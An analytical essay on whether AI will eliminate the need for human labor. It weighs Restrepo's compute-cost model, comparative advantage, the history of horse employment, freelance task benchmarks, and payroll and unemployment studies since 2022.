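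Before AGI, more machines make each worker more valuable, because production needs both. Afterward, compute and labor simply add up, so doubling the compute does nothing for what a worker contributes. A worker is worth the compute he saves:

highest possible wage = A × CEU

People who do supplementary work earn less than this limit. If they earned more, it would pay to replace them.

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. He gives no dollar price for compute. As an illustration, if a computer performing 10¹⁵ operations a second costs $2 an hour to rent, and replacing a worker takes 10¹⁶ operations a second, the wage cap is 10 × $2, or $20 an hour. If compute then becomes ten times cheaper, the cap falls to $2.

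The estimates are too uncertain to say what the cap would be. At the assumed price, it could be anywhere from $2 to $2,000 an hour, and an AI system may need much more or less computation than a brain. It would be better to measure directly what AI costs when it does a worker's most demanding task. If AI could do that task and the worker's pay still stayed far above that cost for many years, this would count against the model.

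#### Labor's share tends to zero

When all bottleneck work runs on compute, the labor share can be no more than

CEU × H / (Q + CEU × H)

with everybody who works included in H. The number of people and the compute needed to replace them stay the same while Q keeps growing, so the fraction tends to zero.

This could take many years. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second. Eight billion brains at 10¹⁶ operations a second each would have 80,000 times that capacity. If compute doubled every year, it would match the brains after about 16 years, and the upper limit on the labor share would fall to 10 percent about three years later. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the combined power of all human brains, but Restrepo gives that figure for a single brain. The error implies that computers overtook the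 combined power of human brains long ago.

Restrepo gives no date, so a high labor share in 2040 would not refute his result. To make it testable, he would have to say how fast compute will grow and when machines will be able to do the remaining work.

The result shows that the employment version guarantees little. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. Years later, income is 1,000 and the same number of workers receive 70. Everybody has a job and average pay is up by about 17 percent, so a defender of the new-jobs argument could claim that both the employment and wage versions had come true. But labor's share has fallen from 60 percent to 7 percent, and workers who own no compute would have to bid against its owners for land and anything else in fixed supply.

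Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower wages than they had before any automation by AI. If they did, some of them could go back to producing as they used to, and the economy would gain. He accepts that this argument fails if they need land or energy that the AI economy also uses. The argument is also about total wages, so some groups of workers could lose a great deal.

His model doesn't test whether people would have jobs, because in it everybody works at whatever wage the market sets. If the cap fell below the legal minimum wage, or below what people need to live on, many might not work at all.

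The path to this economy could be smooth or abrupt. If compute is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and wages adjust gradually. If the constraint is learning how to automate each task, a group of workers can see their pay drop suddenly when firms automate the last task that required them. Until then, those workers may earn a large premium because their work limits the rest of production. High pay for a skill is therefore poor evidence that it is safe from automation. Lichtenberg sees this pattern in data-center construction, where workers earn about 32 percent more than on other building projects, but any building boom could raise pay.

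### The argument from comparative advantage

A common defense of human work relies on comparative advantage, a principle that goes back to Ricardo. Suppose an AI using one unit of compute can write 10 reports or answer 20 calls in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or answer 10 calls. The AI is better at both. But in the time it takes to answer one call, the AI could have written half a report, and the person only a tenth of one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in answering calls. As long as compute is scarce, the economy produces more if people answer calls and AI writes reports.

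Restrepo presents and answers this defense using Amodei's image of AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center" that people trade with. He accepts that people can still do useful work but rejects the idea that AI will leave whole areas of essential work to them. Ricardo's principle requires only one of the two countries to specialize. If one country is far larger, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative price.

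In the example, once there is enough compute to answer calls as well, a call is worth half a report, whoever answers it. A person who answers 10 calls an hour saves half a unit of compute. If a unit costs $4 an hour, no employer will pay that person more than $2 an hour.

Restrepo's reply is convincing on pay. Comparative advantage means people have something useful to do, but it doesn't set a lower limit on what they earn. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some kind of work after the tractor arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them. The principle therefore supports the employment version only if people can live on the resulting wage and employers may legally pay it.

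It is also weaker than the task model's assumption that people's advantage lies in the newest tasks and is large enough for firms to hire them at current wages. One way to see which view fits better is to watch which tasks AI takes on as compute becomes cheaper. Specialization is protecting people if AI stays out of the tasks they have moved into, but AI's costs will increasingly set their pay if it spreads into those tasks too.

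### Objections to Restrepo's model

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo's model but dispute several of its assumptions. The model assumes that doubling both labor and compute doubles output. Rare minerals could prevent that, because adding compute doesn't increase the amount in the ground. As people get richer, they also shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment, and they may stop wanting more of some things. Work that looks supplementary today could become more important to a richer society.

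Some people might also want to work for its own sake, to be creative or to keep learning. This gives some support to the employment version of the claim but not the wage version, since people who enjoy a job may do it for very little pay.

Thompson and colleagues are less confident than Restrepo that workers will gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers would be moving from partial to full automation. Thompson and Autor found that wages have fallen when automation took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI might also gain enough political power to pay workers less than their work is worth. That would undermine Restrepo's reassurance about total wages, which relies on competitive markets.

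They also doubt that compute will keep growing so fast. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. They cite an estimate that, for many tasks computer vision can already do, people will remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year.

These are good reasons to expect delay, but they don't show that the outcome would be different. The chip figures are also old, and software has made up for much of the slowdown. Thompson and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. The cost of completing a task with AI is the useful measure, since it reflects both chips and algorithms.

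### Work that people want other people to do

A serious objection to the idea that compute can replace anybody is that spectators value human struggle and achievement, so a machine that runs faster than any sprinter doesn't replace the sprinter. If enough spending goes to work that people value because a human does it, people could keep a large share of income even when machines can do everything else.

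Restrepo responds that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on seeing a person. He also asks whether anybody would keep sick children away from a better AI doctor. The argument is persuasive when the customer mainly wants a result, such as getting well, but it doesn't work for sport, where the customer is buying a human performance.

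If only people can do some kinds of work, how much that work protects labor depends on how spending on it changes as people get richer. Suppose households always spend a fifth of their income on it, and all of that money goes to the workers. The labor share then can't fall below 20 percent, however much machines produce, and if the economy grows tenfold, so does total pay for this work. But if households keep buying the same amount at the same price, the same growth reduces this work's share of income to 2 percent.

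Thompson and colleagues show that the economy could grow without limit in either case, because machines need only be able to do enough of the work, not all of it. Work that only humans can do would therefore become a bottleneck only if people wanted more and more of it or were willing to pay ever higher prices for it.

Even a high share of spending might not support many jobs. Millions of people can watch the same few athletes. A nurse or a nanny looks after only a few people at a time, so the same spending would employ many more of them. But their customers also care about results and might accept a machine.

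Society could also reserve work for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. If there were enough of these jobs, wages could keep rising even after machines could do everything. But the restrictions might not last. If AI judges proved fairer than human ones, it would be hard to justify leaving trials to people, and worshippers might become unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

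Korinek and Suh also simulate a government that limits automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. In the baseline AGI scenario, the limits begin to matter after 14 years, and wages then keep rising instead of collapsing. The country gives up little output at first but eventually almost all of what it could have had, which would make the policy increasingly hard to defend.

Researchers can study demand for human work wherever a machine already offers a cheaper version that customers can't tell from the human one in a blind test. They could record what share of spending goes to the human version as incomes rise, and how many people it employs. If neither figure fell much over several years, this would be evidence against Restrepo's premise that enough compute can replace anybody. If the human version became a small luxury, like handmade furniture, it could not employ most of the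 workforce.

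## Whether past technologies are a fair guide to AI

The odds a forecaster gives a new case depend on which past cases they compare it with, which philosophers call the reference-class problem. For example, an insurer pricing a policy for a 50-year-old smoker who runs marathons could use the death rate of smokers or that of marathon runners, and the two rates differ. AI also belongs to more than one group. It is a labor-saving technology, and people have kept working through two centuries of those. It may also become a machine that can do nearly everything one kind of worker can do, and the best-known earlier example of that is the engine that replaced the horse.

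The philosopher of science John Norton offers a way to choose. In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), he argues that no general rule makes it safe to reason from past cases to new ones, and that each such inference depends on facts about its subject. A chemist who finds that a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C can conclude that all bismuth does, because bismuth is an element and samples of an element generally melt at the same temperature. She can't draw the same kind of conclusion from a few samples of wax that melt at 91°C, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures.

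By this standard, the record of people finding new work is a good guide to AI only if whatever made it possible still holds.

### What made the earlier recoveries possible

Leontief thought the machines of the Industrial Revolution pushed wages up because they needed people to run them. In a 1983 chapter that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, he wrote that the machines took over physical effort but required more and more mental work to control. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a discussion posted on LessWrong, gives a related explanation. People could build machines much faster than the population grew, so human labor became the scarce ingredient in production.

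Both explanations assume that machines could not do the work people took up next. The equipment that replaced telephone operators could connect calls but couldn't type a letter or carry a plate, so young women could still find work in offices and restaurants.

It also helped that spending grew, investment booms created jobs, and most machines spread slowly enough for young people to avoid dying trades. It is hard to tell from history how much each of these mattered by itself, because in every case so far machines were also unable to do most of the work that people moved into. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes Leontief's 1982 warning that past experience was no longer a reliable guide, because machines were starting to replace the human nervous system as well as muscle.

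Optimists often list the printing press, the steam engine, electricity and the computer as separate successes. The blog Jabberwocking counts only one, the Industrial Revolution, and asks why anybody would expect a single case to predict the next. Laplace's rule of succession shows how much the count matters. It starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, and then gives

chance that the next case succeeds = (past successes + 1) / (past cases + 2)

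One success in one case gives a probability of 2/3, or 67 percent, and ten in ten give 11/12, or 92 percent. The fair number of cases to count is probably more than one, since tractors and telephone switches affected different workers in different places. But it is smaller than the number usually listed, because many of these technologies spread through the same few growing economies.

The rule also assumes that AI is the same kind of case as past technologies, which the two sides dispute. Ten recoveries in employment after the arrival of machines that could not do workers' next tasks are little evidence about whether employment would recover after the arrival of a machine that could.

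### How horses gained work and then lost it

Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of labor would therefore shrink as the role of horses had. He thought it was as wrong to claim that a displaced worker can always find a job in another industry as to claim that displaced horses could always have found other productive work.

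Horses are a better comparison than they seem, because for a long time new technology gave them more work. According to the online essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a horse towing a canal boat could move about 50 times as much as a horse pulling a cart. Some observers therefore expected canals to reduce the need for horses, but people shipped so much more that overall demand for horses held steady or grew.

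Railways destroyed some of the work horses did. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and horses took them. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The American figures show both the rise and the collapse:

| Year | All horses and mules (millions) | On farms (millions) |
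|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | |
| 1880 | 12.2 | |
| 1900 | 24.0 | |
| 1910 | 27.2 | |
| 1920 | 26.6 | Almost 26 |
| 1930 | | 19.1 |
| 1940 | | 14.5 |
| 1950 | | 7.8 |
| 1958 | | 3.3 |

The first column comes from the US Department of Agriculture's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), which counts two colts as one horse. Some of the early censuses left out animals in towns, so the true rise was less steep than the column shows. The second column comes from *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

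The number of horses and mules on American farms fell by nearly nine-tenths in 38 years, and many of those left did little work. Csorba reports that only about a third of farms used a horse or mule for a day or more of farm work in 1956, and two-thirds of those used them for fewer than ten days. The animals lasted longest in parts of the South, where many farmers grew too little cotton or tobacco to afford a tractor.

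The engine replaced horses, which the railway had not done, because it could travel without rails and people kept improving it. A 1915 tractor sales booklet said farmers would always need some horses for light jobs. As late as 1940, most farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

Someone studying horses in 1900 would have found that they had adapted successfully for decades. Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017) quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who joke that such a person might have warned against a "lump of equine labor fallacy." Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that most workers would still have useful tasks in a far more automated economy. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* replies that people could have said the same about horses a century earlier.

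### What people have that horses lacked

The usual reply is that people differ from horses in three ways: they own things, they buy things and they can retrain.

Ownership can protect people's income but not their jobs. A worker who owns shares in an AI company gets part of its earnings even if nobody employs him. Votes have a similar effect. Leontief remarked that horses would have fared very differently if they could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, and he recommended shorter working hours and income support. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can restrict technologies by law or revolt. Fabius Maximus objects that voters have almost never stopped automation. In any case, if a government has to protect jobs by law, it is making up for new work that didn't appear.

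The owners of machines can be customers, so businesses' need for customers doesn't guarantee that workers will have wages. What the owners buy need not involve human work. Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse. Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry* dates the low point in American horse numbers to the 1970s, with a slow recovery since. Demand for human company and care may be much larger than demand for pony rides, but nobody knows how much larger.

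Some optimists add that AI will make living cheaper, so that people could manage on lower wages. Horses also became cheaper to feed, as the price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, partly because tractors reduced demand for it. But keeping a horse also took shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

Retraining is the best of the three replies. Horses could move from coaches to delivery carts, but they couldn't learn other kinds of work. People can learn almost any kind, which protected them against machines that did one thing. Retraining protects people less if machines learn new work faster than they do. In Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, worries that AI will end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs."

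Leontief's forecast has not come true. American unemployment was above 10 percent when he was writing in 1982, but it has mostly been far lower since, and typical real pay has not fallen. He set no date, so this doesn't refute him, but it does show that he overestimated computers, which he thought were already replacing mental work in services even faster than in factories. Because the computers of the 1980s could do so little of the work that came next, we can't learn from their history what happens when machines can do most of it. Still, today's pessimists could also be decades early.

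### Amodei's argument from breadth and speed

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI differs from past technologies, in part because of its breadth. People who lost work to earlier machines could usually move to a similar job that the machines couldn't do. A bookkeeper, for example, might become an insurance clerk. According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei thinks AI affects all these similar jobs at once and is also well suited to the new jobs that would normally appear, because most of them involve thinking.

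Amodei also argues that AI is improving from low to high ability, as it did in programming. If the same happens across office work, the people who lose out will be those with particular levels of ability, whatever their profession, so moving to another profession would not help them much.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reports that Amodei expects AI to match all human abilities within two years, but expects businesses to take longer to use it. Amodei has been better at forecasting what AI can do than how fast it will spread. In early 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing up to 90 percent of software code within six to nine months. This was roughly right for Anthropic, but in most other businesses the figure was still 20 to 40 percent in January 2026. Slow adoption gives workers more time to adjust, but there may still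 be no other jobs for them to move to.

The breadth of AI's abilities threatens the new-jobs argument more than the speed of its spread. A machine with narrow abilities that spread quickly could cause a terrible decade, but people would then find other work. If its abilities were broad, it could do that other work too, even if it spread slowly. Korinek told Transformer that people would have "nothing to switch to" because machines would learn the new jobs as well.

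Amodei himself sees forces in the other direction. Fortune (2026) reports that in May he mentioned both the Jevons paradox, the observation that people often use more of something when it becomes cheaper to produce, and Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that a system can go no faster than its slowest part allows. Applied to a job, the law says that

highest possible increase in output per worker = 1 / share of the work that people still do

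If AI instantly does 90 percent of an accountant's work, she can serve up to 10 times as many clients. The same number of accountants will keep their jobs if clients want 10 times as much accounting. If AI does 99 percent, clients have to want 100 times as much. If AI does all the work, no increase in demand will keep her employed unless clients insist on a human accountant. Rising demand, known in this context as the Jevons paradox, can therefore protect jobs for a long time and then stop protecting them, as happened with horses.

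### The case for continuity

The Wall Street Journal published a debate between David Autor, Martha Gimbel and Korinek on June 28, 2026. Autor, whose research on new job titles is the main evidence that new work keeps appearing, argued that technology not only automates work but also complements people's work and "creates new expertise and new work" (MIT News, *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, 2026). He does not expect human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value.

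That is a modest claim, because human judgment could keep some value and still earn very little. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) also set out a framework for scenarios that range from gradual automation to the complete obsolescence of human labor, and they call the future highly uncertain.

In 2025, Gimbel, who directs the Budget Lab, a policy research center at Yale, and her colleagues found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had when computers and the internet spread. This is good evidence that AI had so far affected occupations much as earlier technologies did, but it can't show whether more capable AI will do the same.

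Korinek's case depends on AI that can do everything people can. *What if Labor Becomes Unnecessary* (Autor, Korinek and Sarin, 2026), a discussion in The New York Times, includes the argument that if human labor is no longer the bottleneck in production, the gains from growth may permanently stop going to workers. Korinek could therefore accept everything Autor says about past technologies and still disagree with him about AI.

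Another argument for continuity is that something is always scarce. The New York Times' *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won’t happen* quotes the economist Alex Imas, who advises people to start by asking what becomes scarce. Food was scarce first, then manufactured goods, then technical knowledge, and each time people found work supplying the scarce thing. But scarcity helps workers only if people are the ones who can supply what is scarce, and the next scarce thing might be land, energy or computer chips.

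Transformer reports a more practical reason to expect continuity: organizations change slowly. Electricity took decades to transform industry because factories had to redesign their buildings and methods. In late 2024, Acemoglu estimated that AI would be ready to take over or heavily assist only about 5 percent of jobs over the next decade.

Economists disagree about how AI will affect the number of jobs. Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor* describes a Wall Street Journal panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Eight expected no change in the number of jobs, five (including Acemoglu and Restrepo) expected a net loss, and two expected a net gain.

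The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the wider dispute to two questions: when AI will do many work tasks reliably, and how many new jobs will appear and how quickly.

### A test on paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how much paid computer work AI can already do by itself. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analyses. Half of the projects had taken a person more than about 11 hours. An AI agent gets the same instructions and files as the freelancer, and human judges then decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

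In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21 percent.

This is strong evidence for Amodei's claims about speed and breadth, at least for work on a computer. The projects come from many trades, and the best score rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. An office worker who loses a job and turns to freelance design or data analysis may well find AI already doing that work.

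The index is weaker evidence about new work, because it covers old trades such as animation and architectural drawing, which offer plenty of examples for a model to learn from. It shows that AI can quickly improve at kinds of work it did badly a year earlier, but not that it can do work nobody has done before. It also leaves out physical work and jobs that mostly involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring.

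### What happened to the jobs AI created

The jobs AI has created are a more direct test because they are new. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026) lists forward-deployed engineers, AI trainers, conversation designers and remote robot operators among them.

Nobody has a good count of the new jobs AI has created. The official American list of occupations dates from 2018 and has no separate entry for prompt engineers, AI trainers, model evaluators or forward-deployed engineers. LinkedIn estimated in January 2026 that AI had added about 1.3 million jobs worldwide, or roughly one for every 2,700 workers, including data annotators, AI engineers and forward-deployed engineers. We can't tell from a small early count how large these occupations will become, just as Marx's readers couldn't from his count of railway and telegraph workers.

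Some employers offered **prompt engineers** more than $300,000 a year in 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that searches for the job on Indeed had jumped from 2 per million in January 2023 to 144 per million that April, then fallen back to between 20 and 30. Machines could do much of the work almost from the start. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose instructions, try them out and keep the best. The results matched or beat instructions written by people on most of the test tasks. The job also faded because newer models understood ordinary requests better and employees in other jobs learned to write their own prompts.

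**AI trainers** write sample answers for models and rate the models' own answers. Mercor, which recruits them, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day in total. That averages about $50 each, so most of them can't have been working full time. Machines have taken over some of the rating. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which an AI model, instead of people, judges which answers are less harmful. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI dismissed about 500 trainers, a third of the team, and said it would hire many more specialists. People were still doing the work, but it required more expertise than before.

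**Model evaluators** judge how good an AI system's answers are. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Developers now use models for much routine evaluation. People have kept judging harder cases for longer, as in the original Remote Labor Index.

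**Forward-deployed engineers** work with a customer's staff to fit software to the business. The software company Palantir used the title long before language models existed, so AI expanded the job rather than creating it. The Financial Times reported that advertisements for the job rose by more than 800 percent between January and September 2025, from a small base. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the job AI now does. AI can write much of the code, but the engineer also has to find out how the customer's business works.

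In the first three jobs, machines took over routine parts within a few years, whereas AT&T took decades to replace its operators. That fits the pessimists' prediction that people will keep new tasks only briefly. But these are probably among the easiest new jobs to automate, since AI companies understand them well, have the data and pay for the work themselves. New jobs in other industries may last longer. Ravindran and colleagues describe Indian sanitation workers who have retrained to operate sewer-cleaning robots, a job that depends on physical equipment and conditions underground.

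### What task tests leave out

An agent in the Remote Labor Index starts with finished instructions that somebody else has prepared, whereas a freelancer has to find a client, work out what the client wants and often revise the result.

Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, draws a similar distinction. Jason Furman once ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers with a staff of about 35, and he believes that about ten people with AI could now do most of what it did then. But he considers what the council should do in the future a separate and more important question. New work often begins with that kind of decision. Before anybody had built a website, no client could have ordered one, and no test could have included building one.

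A high score also doesn't show that an employer will use the machine. The employer has to consider the machine's cost, the damage from its mistakes, who is legally responsible for them and whether customers prefer a person. Ravindran and colleagues describe companies that automated customer service aggressively and then brought people back because quality had suffered.

Tests can also understate the threat to jobs, because employers can rearrange work to suit machines. A reader of the essay on horses points out that cities rebuilt their roads for cars and removed the places to tie up a horse, which made horses less useful. Similarly, a person whose job is mostly talking to colleagues may become less productive once most of those colleagues are AI systems, even if the person's abilities haven't changed.

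A better test would track how long people keep doing newly created tasks, including physical ones, before machines take them over. If people still did most of these tasks after ten years, past technologies would look like a fair guide. If machines usually took them over within two or three years, the comparison with horses would seem much more apt.

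## Labor-market data since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists don't yet have ten years of data on what happens to the tasks AI creates. So far, they have compared occupations that AI can affect a great deal with those it can't, and people who use AI with people who don't.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from the payroll processor ADP. It follows between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of American employers. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the latest covers data through June 2026.

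Occupations are sorted into five groups by exposure to AI. Yank-Jacobs (2026) explains in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that a task counts as exposed if AI can speed it up by 50 percent or more. Exposure therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it. An occupation can also be highly exposed because AI makes its workers more productive, which may lead employers to want more of them.

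Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. If it had grown equally in both, 100 exposed workers would have become 110. They became 89 instead:

shortfall = 1 − 89 / 110 ≈ 19 percent

The same calculation gave 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these companies rose by about 6 percent, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group.

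The exposed occupations employed about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 at the start, so their decline reduced this age group's employment by about 6 percentage points. Like the women who might have become telephone operators, young people got more jobs in less exposed occupations, but at these companies those jobs added back only a little over 4 points, about two-thirds of the loss.

Employers made the change by hiring fewer beginners. Young workers in the most exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. But layoffs may be starting to contribute in some places. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of unemployment claims in California that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

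The type of AI use seems to matter too. Anthropic's index of how people use its model Claude separates conversations in which Claude does a task from those in which it helps a person do it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell most in occupations where Claude mostly does the task. Where it mostly helps, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge people learn from textbooks more easily than knowledge they pick up on the job, which beginners have little of.

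They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and two of their own checks weaken the case that it did. When they adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from zero. This is hard to interpret because, if AI replaces what colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as pandemic disruption to their schooling.

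The other check compares the payroll data with the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was about 13 points in the payroll data but 2 in the survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the most exposed occupations. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses explains part of the difference. Some young people may also have found similar work at employers outside the ADP sample, in which case the payroll data overstate the loss.

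### Danish workplaces that adopted chatbots

Because ADP hides employers' names, Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't check whether the companies that stopped hiring beginners were the ones using AI. Danish records make that check possible. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024.

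The comparison is between changes over time:

estimated effect = change in adopters' pay − change in non-adopters' pay

If pay rose by 5 percent in both groups, the estimated effect would be zero, even if adopters earned more to begin with. The actual estimates for pay and hours were all close to zero, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day.

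Danish employers also cut back on early-career workers in exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use cut back no more than workplaces that didn't. This is the best evidence that something other than AI caused the early part of the decline.

This evidence is inconclusive because an employer that hasn't adopted AI might still stop hiring beginners, either because it expects to need fewer of them or because it is losing customers to a rival that has adopted it. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could do long office tasks on their own, and the American gap has grown since. The decline for exposed young workers has been steepest in the U.S. states that use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways.

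The Danish survey also recorded new tasks directly, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo could only infer them from the labor share. Among chatbot users whose employers did nothing to promote the technology, about 8 percent said that chatbots had created entirely new tasks for them. Where employers did promote it, about 17 percent said so. The new tasks included checking the quality of AI's work and writing rules for its use. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had new tasks because of chatbots.

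AI creates new human tasks quickly, but the people who took them on didn't work longer hours or earn more, which suggests the tasks filled time within existing jobs. Among chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the time they saved on other work. The survey can't show how long people will keep the new tasks, and machines already do some of the checking.

People who adopted chatbots were also somewhat more likely to change occupation, often to IT support or office work. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to raise the average, and people who change jobs for better pay may be unusually ambitious whether or not they use a chatbot.

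### Unemployment and the search for work

The Budget Lab at Yale regularly looks for effects of AI across the whole American labor market. Fortune's *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real* (2025) reported that the Lab's first analysis described the troubles of particular groups as "lightning strikes" and not a "house fire." In the latest analysis, published on October 14, 2026, the Lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. Changes in the mix of occupations still didn't clearly follow AI's arrival.

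This is compatible with a large gap among beginners. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in exposed occupations. A 19 percent shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations therefore equals little more than 1 percent of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in figures for the whole economy.

Findings differ on whether unemployment has risen more among workers who are more exposed to AI. Economists at SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, found that since 2022 it has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. But *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a November article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found a larger rise in more exposed occupations, especially among young people.

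The results may depend on how researchers rate exposure and which groups they compare. The government's monthly household survey, the usual source for unemployment data, also has too few people to compare exposure groups within a narrow age range, according to a review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so people looking for a first job, who seem to be having the most trouble, have no occupation and are left out of the comparison.

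Kaymak found that exposed workers weren't losing their jobs any faster. They were taking longer to find new ones. A standard formula shows how this raises unemployment:

steady unemployment rate = s / (s + f)

Here s is the share of workers who lose or leave their jobs each month and become unemployed, and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job each month. If s is 1.5 percent and f is 35 percent, unemployment settles at about 4.1 percent. If f drops to 25 percent, unemployment settles at about 5.7 percent, even though workers are no more likely to be dismissed.

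Two articles from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond suggest that AI could account for only part of the slowdown. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates*, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) report that job-finding fell more among workers from highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculate that less exposed workers account for about half of the overall decline since mid-2023, and they call AI exposure "an important but not dominant factor." Even that could overstate AI's role, because job-finding among the more exposed workers may have fallen for other reasons.

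New graduates should be among the first to suffer if employers are replacing beginners with AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compares recent graduates' unemployment rate in June to August 2026 with the rates in earlier summers, among older graduates and among young people without degrees. It finds no significant increase in any comparison. Counting graduates who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate didn't rise significantly either.

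This doesn't contradict the payroll study as much as it seems to. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer and now works in a restaurant isn't unemployed, so unemployment among graduates could stay flat while they took worse jobs. Some young women similarly ended up in restaurants when their cities automated the telephone exchange. Testing this would require tracking which jobs the graduates of 2026 took and what those jobs paid.

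### A jobs boom or missing jobs?

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay arguing that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarizes his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there were about as many job openings as unemployed people, and the employment rate for people in their prime working years was close to its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate.

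McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has weakened. He attributes the labor market's overall stability to AI's uneven abilities, noting that no occupation on the Labor Department's list has all its tasks handled by Claude. His employer sells AI and would benefit if people feared it less, but his conclusion contradicts his chief executive's warnings.

He added that he didn't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI." It helps that this forecast has a date, but if unemployment rises by July 2027, people will have to agree on the cause before they can say whether he was wrong.

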